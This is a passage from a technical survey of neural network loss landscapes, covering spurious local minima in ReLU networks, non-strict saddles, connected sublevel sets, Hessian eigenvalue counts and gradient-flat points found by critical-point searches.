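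The runs support the claim that gradient descent approaches the thalweg, but they are weak evidence about where it stops. The gradient norms were still between 20 and 50, so the trajectories had not settled at any critical point. Without the step size, one can't tell whether they were still making progress or oscillating. The table also omits the minimum loss, which is needed for comparison. Because the runs used two-layer networks, where every saddle is strict, they do not test the non-strict saddles that keep the general conjecture open.

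## Networks with activation functions: what carries over and what does not

With an activation function σ, the predictions of a network with one hidden layer are W_2σ(W_1X) instead of W_2W_1X, and the proofs that every local minimum is global no longer apply. A common choice of σ is the ReLU, which sends z to max(z, 0).

### The step that fails

The loss of a linear network depends on the weights only through their product Z, so it can be written as F(Z). *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2018) shows that, for any differentiable F and any network without a bottleneck, this is enough to make every critical point with ∇F(Z) ≠ 0 a saddle.

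A network with an activation function has no such matrix Z. Let E be the matrix of errors (predictions minus targets), with one column per sample. The gradient of the squared loss with respect to W_1 is

W_2ᵀE Xᵀ for a linear network, and (W_2ᵀE ∘ σ′(W_1X))Xᵀ with an activation function,

where ∘ multiplies matching entries. In the linear case EXᵀ is ∇F(Z), and the proofs remove the other factors until only ∇F(Z) = 0 remains. The factor σ′(W_1X) blocks this, because it differs from sample to sample and from unit to unit. For a ReLU it is 1 on the samples where the unit's input is positive and 0 where it is negative. Each hidden unit therefore adds up the errors over its own set of samples. All these sums can be zero even though a different division of the samples among the units would give a lower loss.

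Once a network has an activation function, most changes of basis in the hidden layer change its predictions. In a ReLU network, one can still swap hidden units, or multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, without changing the predictions.

### A spurious minimum with two hidden units

Yun and colleagues prove that spurious minima exist for almost every practical data set. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

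- The network has one hidden layer with at least two units, a single output, and biases.
- The training inputs are all different.
- No linear function plus a constant fits the targets exactly.
- The activation function has one slope for positive inputs and a different slope for negative ones. The positive slope must be above zero and the other must not be negative. This covers the ReLU and the leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope on the negative side.

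The loss then has a spurious local minimum at the level of the best linear fit.

Three samples are enough to see why. Let the inputs be 0, 1 and 2 and the targets 0, 0 and 6. The best straight line is 3x − 1, which predicts −1, 2 and 5 and has loss ½(1 + 4 + 1) = 3. A ReLU network can do better, since 6·ReLU(x − 1) fits all three samples exactly. Now consider the weights that compute

ReLU(3x + 1) + 0·ReLU(2) − 2.

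The first unit's inputs on the three samples are 1, 4 and 7, and the second unit's input is always 2. These numbers all stay positive after any small change to the weights, so the ReLU has no effect and the network still computes a straight line. No line has a loss below 3, so this point is a local minimum, and it is spurious because the global minimum is 0.

In the general proof, Yun and colleagues also raise the hidden biases until every unit is active on every sample, and use the output bias to cancel the shift. To find a point with lower loss for arbitrary data, they split the samples into groups with low and high linear predictions and assign one hidden unit to each group. The predictions of the two groups can then move in opposite directions. In the example, this changes the predictions from (−1, 2, 5) to (−0.25, 1.25, 4.25) and reduces the loss to 2.34.

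The spurious minimum lies on a plateau. Near this point, the settings of the network's seven weights and biases that compute 3x − 1 form a five-dimensional family. We can leave the plateau along a path that never increases the loss. The second unit's output weight is zero, so we can first change that unit from ReLU(2) to ReLU(x − 1) without changing any prediction. We then reduce the first unit's output weight and the output bias to zero while raising the second unit's output weight to 6. At a fraction t of the way through this second step, the loss is 3(1 − t)². Gradient descent cannot follow this path from the starting point because the gradient there is zero.

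This construction relies on the linear pieces of the ReLU. For smooth activation functions, Yun and colleagues give one counterexample instead of a theorem about general data. The inputs are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½), with targets 0, 0 and 1. The third input is the midpoint of the other two, so a linear function plus a constant cannot be 0 at those two and 1 at the third. The best such function predicts ⅓ everywhere and has loss ⅓. A network with two hidden units can fit the data exactly, but it also has a local minimum with loss ⅓. The counterexample works for the sigmoid, tanh, arctan and several other activation functions.

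### What a small nonlinearity does

The theorem of Yun and colleagues also covers the slopes 1 + ε and 1 for any ε > 0, however small. This is surprising at first, because at ε = 0 the network is linear and has no spurious minima. In the three-sample example, the minima at level 3 hardly change when ε becomes positive, but a lower minimum appears. If h(z) = z + ε·ReLU(z), the network

(6/ε)h(x − 1) − (6/(ε + ε²))h(x + 1) + 12/ε

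agrees with 6·ReLU(x − 1) on all three samples, so its loss is zero. For ε = 0.01 its output weights are about 600 in size, and they go to infinity as ε goes to zero. In any bounded part of the weight space, a tiny ε changes the loss only slightly. The new global minimum comes in from infinity, which is possible because the sublevel regions are unbounded.

Nondegenerate critical points survive a small perturbation, but degenerate ones need not. A linear network with one hidden unit and no biases, trained on inputs 1 and 2 with targets 1 and 2, has loss 2.5(1 − vw)², with a saddle at the origin and two curves of minima. Replacing the output vwx with v·tanh(εwx)/ε, which approaches vwx as ε goes to zero, leaves the Hessian at the origin unchanged, so the saddle keeps its index of 1. But the minima disappear for every ε > 0, because doubling a positive input to tanh less than doubles the output,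 so no weights fit both targets. The loss approaches zero as w shrinks and v grows, but never reaches it. With a little weight decay, the linear loss instead has two isolated, nondegenerate minima, which survive if ε is small enough.

Alexander (2026), in *The Non-Linearity Perturbation Threshold*, gives an example where the minima split instead. The activation function is (1 − τ)z + τ·tanh(z), which is linear at τ = 0 and tanh at τ = 1. Two hidden units share one input, and both output weights are fixed at 1. At τ = 0 the loss depends only on the sum of the two hidden weights, so the minima form a line. As τ increases, two separate minima replace the line, with a saddle between them where the two weights are equal.

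For larger networks, Alexander adds a penalty of α/2 times the sum of squared hidden weights and asks how large τ must be before the minimum becomes degenerate. With m hidden units, d inputs and fixed output weights, the linear loss depends on only d combinations of the md hidden weights. Its Hessian therefore has (m − 1)d zero eigenvalues, which the penalty raises to α. As τ grows, the smallest eigenvalue can fall back to zero. At this threshold, typically either two families of critical points cross or the minimum becomes a saddle between two new minima. For tanh, the change is close to the second pattern because tanh has zero second derivative at zero.

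The Morse-theoretic part describes a small neighbourhood just after such a split. Each of the two new minima attaches a 0-handle, and the saddle attaches a 1-handle that joins them. The number of minima minus the number of saddles is 2 − 1 = 1, the same as before the split, when there was a single minimum. Alexander states that the result is local and does not determine the topology of the whole landscape.

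In the computations, α is 0.004 and there are five inputs. The threshold for τ is 0.37 with 3 hidden units, 0.72 with 10 and 0.99 with 15. With 20 or more units, the eigenvalue stays positive up to τ = 1. In a wide network each hidden unit has small weights, and tanh is almost linear for small inputs.

Alexander also derives a formula for the threshold, but the derivation contains an error. If h is the mixed activation function, w_j and v_j are the incoming and outgoing weights of unit j, and r is the error on a sample, then the curvature when each w_j moves in a direction u_j is the average over the data of

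(Σ v_j h′(w_j·x) u_j·x)² + r Σ v_j h″(w_j·x)(u_j·x)²,

plus α Σ‖u_j‖². Along the directions that are flat at τ = 0, the first term starts at zero and is never negative, so it cannot lower the eigenvalue. Only the second term can, and it needs a nonzero error. Alexander's formula keeps part of the first term and drops the second as negligible. It also leads to the claim that a threshold always exists for tanh, which fails if the errors are small enough compared with α. The thresholds above do not depend on the formula, because they come from the full Hessian.

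The theory also covers only two-layer networks, and its main theorem assumes that only the hidden weights are trained. Without the penalty, the linear network's minimum is already degenerate and there is no threshold. The proofs checked in Lean cover only the linear case, τ = 0.

### Two ReLUs that learn a linear map

A ReLU network can compute any linear function a·x exactly, since a·x = ReLU(a·x) − ReLU(−a·x). Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi (2026), in *When Both Layers Learn*, study how a network with two hidden units learns such a function. It computes

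v_1ReLU(w_1·x) − v_2ReLU(w_2·x)

with v_1 and v_2 positive, and the inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution. They prove that, for the average loss over this distribution, every critical point is of one of two kinds. At a global minimum, v_1w_1 = a and v_2w_2 = −a. At a non-strict saddle,

v_1w_1 = (c + 1)a and v_2w_2 = ca, with c > 0 or c < −1.

At these saddles both hidden units are active on the same half of the input space. For c > 0 the network computes ReLU(a·x), which is correct when a·x is positive and zero otherwise. For c < −1 it is correct only when a·x is negative. Within each range, changing c does not change the predictions, so the saddles form continuous families, all with loss ¼‖a‖².

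To see how the loss falls near these saddles, fix v_1 = v_2 = 1 and let θ be the angle between w_1 and w_2. For small θ, the standard formula for the average product of two ReLUs gives a loss of

¼‖a‖² + ¼‖w_1 − w_2 − a‖² − ‖w_1‖‖w_2‖θ³/(6π),

up to higher powers of θ. The second term depends only on the difference between the two weight vectors, so half of all directions are flat. If we keep w_1 − w_2 = a and move both vectors sideways by the same amount, they are no longer parallel and the loss falls, but only at third order. In a two-layer linear network every saddle is strict, whatever the target. Here the ReLU creates non-strict saddles at the same depth and for a linear target.

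Tinaz and colleagues then show that gradient descent avoids these saddles if it starts with small random hidden weights and with output weights of opposite signs. The early updates to w_1 point mostly along a, and those to w_2 along −a, so the angle between the two vectors soon exceeds 90 degrees, whereas at the saddles it is zero. Both layers then grow while keeping their directions, and finally the error shrinks exponentially. The number of training samples only has to be proportional to the input dimension.

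The condition on the signs matters. In experiments with 100-dimensional inputs, runs with two hidden units got stuck only when both output weights started with the same sign, which happens half the time. If both output weights are positive, the network can produce only positive outputs, so it can fit at most half of the target. With more hidden units, the signs are less likely to all agree, and the runs usually succeeded. With four units, no single hidden weight vector lined up with a, but the sum over the units with positive output weights did, and so did the sum over the units with negative output weights.

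### When a layer has as many units as there are samples

Very wide networks allow more general guarantees. In *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, Quynh Nguyen gives conditions under which the loss has no bad valleys. A bad valley is a connected component of the set of parameters with loss below some level, in which the loss cannot get arbitrarily close to its infimum over all parameters. The theorems hold for any loss that is a convex function of the network's predictions.

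The proof uses the convexity of the loss in the network's predictions. Suppose first that the N training inputs are linearly independent, the hidden layers get narrower towards the output, and the activation function is invertible, as the leaky ReLU is. If the later weight matrices have full rank, we can work backwards from any desired predictions to first-layer weights that produce them. A straight line between two sets of predictions then gives a continuous path of weights along which the loss is convex. The later weight matrices are not square, because each layer is narrower than the one before, so the full-rank matrices of each shape form a connected set. A continuous path can therefore also change one setting's later layers into another's while keeping them full rank.

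Most data sets have more samples than input dimensions, so their inputs are not linearly independent. Nguyen uses a hidden layer with at least N units, where N is the number of samples, and changes the biases so that the layer's outputs on the samples are linearly independent. These outputs can then serve as the data for the later layers. This step requires the nonlinearity, because multiplying the data by a matrix never raises their rank.

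| Activation function | Width condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU | one hidden layer with at least N units, and narrowing layers after it | no bad valleys |
| Leaky ReLU | first hidden layer with at least 2N units, and narrowing layers after it | every sublevel region is connected |
| ReLU | every hidden layer with at least N units | no bad valleys |
| ReLU | every hidden layer with at least 2N units | every sublevel region is connected |

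*A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* lowers the 2N in the second row to N + 1 and shows that N units can be too few. Suppose that a two-layer network with k ≤ N hidden units fits the data exactly, and that k of the samples have linearly independent target vectors. The hidden layer's outputs on these samples form a k × k matrix, which must be invertible at every global minimum. Swapping two hidden units gives another global minimum but flips the sign of the determinant, so no path of global minima joins the two. The minima of a linear network are disconnected for the same reason when its hidden layers are too narrow. But the example requires at least k outputs, so it does not show that a network with a single output needs more than N units.

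These theorems are compatible with the spurious minima that Yun and colleagues found. At any width, the weight space contains a region where every hidden unit is active on every sample, and there the network can do no better than a linear model. Sufficient width guarantees that a path leads from the resulting plateaus to lower loss without the loss first increasing.

Unlike the width condition for linear networks, these conditions require a width that grows with the number of training examples, so a million training images would need a layer of at least a million units.

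### Negative curvature at the end of training

Experiments on much narrower networks have also found that two trained networks can usually be joined by a low-loss path in weight space, a property called mode connectivity. Akhtiamov and Thomson tried to reconcile this with the common view that these losses have many local minima, each of which should start a separate piece of the sublevel region. One explanation they considered is that index-1 saddles lie just above the minima and join these pieces at only slightly higher loss. The other is that training does not end at minima.

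To decide between these, they trained small networks on MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (images of clothing), ten times each, and counted the negative eigenvalues of the Hessian at random starting weights and at the end of training.

| Network | Parameters | MNIST, after training | MNIST, random weights | FashionMNIST, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 552 | 233 | 183 | 239 |
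| Fully connected, 2 layers | 7,960 | 1,980 | 1,186 | 3,638 |
| Fully connected, 3 layers | 8,070 | 2,034 | 1,410 | 3,593 |

They concluded that the optimizers had stopped at saddles of high index. If so, the true minima and the index-1 saddles that connect them have even lower losses, and the low-loss region explored in the experiments is already connected.

The counts of negative eigenvalues do not establish this. An index describes the shape of the sublevel region only at a critical point, and Akhtiamov and Thomson do not report how small the gradients were. The random weights they used as a control also have many negative eigenvalues but are not critical points, so a high count does not show that a point is critical.

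Many of the eigenvalues are also close to zero, where their computed signs are unreliable. The convolutional network has ten outputs, and adding the same amount to all ten does not change the cross-entropy loss. Each output has 49 weights and a bias, so there are 50 independent directions in which the parameters can move without changing the loss. The Hessian therefore has at least 50 zero eigenvalues at every setting of the weights, and rounding errors can make some of them look negative.

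The loss without a penalty is therefore not a Morse function. Adding the small weight decay term that Akhtiamov and Thomson rely on does not guarantee that it becomes one; wide linear networks are a counterexample. Because so many eigenvalues are near zero, the index would also depend on the size of the penalty. The max-pooling layers of the convolutional network, which pass on only the largest value in each patch, add kinks that smooth Morse theory does not allow.

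Akhtiamov and Thomson call their experiments preliminary because they used small networks, two data sets and two optimizers. They do not rule out the first explanation. A third possibility is that the minima form connected families, as they do in wide linear networks, in which case no saddles are needed to join them.

### Searches that stop at points that are not critical

Other studies have searched for critical points directly. Dauphin and colleagues in 2014 and Pennington and Bahri in 2017 reported that critical points with a higher loss have a larger share of negative Hessian eigenvalues, and that those with few or none have a loss close to the lowest. Many researchers took this as evidence that neural networks have no bad local minima.

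*Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses* (Frye, Simon and colleagues, 2020) shows that searches for critical points can stop at points that are not critical. One method minimizes the squared length of the gradient, ½‖∇f‖². The gradient of this quantity is the Hessian of f times ∇f, which is zero at critical points and also wherever a nonzero ∇f lies in the null space of the Hessian. Newton's method, which uses the Hessian to predict where the gradient will vanish, also stalls at these noncritical points. The paper calls them gradient-flat.

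Their example is

f(x, y) = ¼x⁴ − 3x² + 9x + 0.9y⁴ + 5y² + 40.

The function's only critical point is the minimum at (−3, 0). At (√2, 0), the slope in the x direction is 9 − 4√2, or about 3.3, but the second derivative in that direction is zero. The slope is smaller there than at any nearby point, so a search that minimizes the size of the gradient gets stuck.

Frye recounts in a doctoral dissertation on the same work, *Finding Critical and Gradient-Flat Points of Deep Neural Network Loss Functions* (2020), that early attempts to reproduce the published results failed and that the cause was unclear. The critical points of a linear autoencoder are known exactly from Baldi and Hornik's work, so the group could use them to test its methods and code. The best method recovered the correct relation between loss and index if the search continued until the squared gradient was below 10⁻¹⁰, but stopping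 at 10⁻² gave a badly wrong relation. When the group kept the data and the architecture but added a smooth activation function, the searches no longer converged properly.

This failure occurs when the gradient has a component along a flat direction. A singular Hessian is not enough to cause it, because linear networks have one too. The loss of a linear network does not change when we change the basis of the hidden units, so its gradient has no component along the flat directions this creates.

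Frye and colleagues then ran 100 searches on an autoencoder with two hidden layers and an activation function, trained on 10,000 MNIST images shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels. Only 14 searches ended at likely critical points. Another 28 ended in gradient-flat regions, and the other 58 ended at neither. In all, 89 searches passed through a point where nearly all of the gradient lay in the Hessian's null space.

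The most gradient-flat points along these searches reproduced the published relation between loss and index, although most of them were not critical. The likely critical points looked quite different, with the same loss as a network whose weights are all zero and a low but nonzero index. Frye writes that the earlier results "need an asterisk". Those results may still be right about how easily networks train, but they are weak evidence about critical points.

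### Speed, generalization and size

Even a correct theorem about the landscape leaves out much of what matters in training. Nguyen points out that connected sublevel regions do not guarantee that gradient descent succeeds. The proofs construct paths by changing layers in a convenient order, while gradient descent follows the slope. These theorems also do not bound how long training takes. Tinaz and colleagues obtain a rate only by following the trajectory, and only for two hidden units and Gaussian inputs.

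The training loss also does not measure error on new data. Without a bottleneck, and with inputs that span the input space, all global minima of a linear network compute the same map Z⋆, so they make the same predictions everywhere. With an activation function, global minima can make different predictions. In the three-sample example, 6·ReLU(x − 1) and 12·ReLU(x − 1.5) both fit the data exactly, but at x = 1.5 the first predicts 3 and the second predicts 0.

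Finally, networks in practical use are far larger than those in these measurements. Akhtiamov and Thomson say it is unclear how to extend their computations to much bigger networks. The Hessian of their largest network has about 65 million entries, while that of a network with a billion weights would have 10¹⁸.
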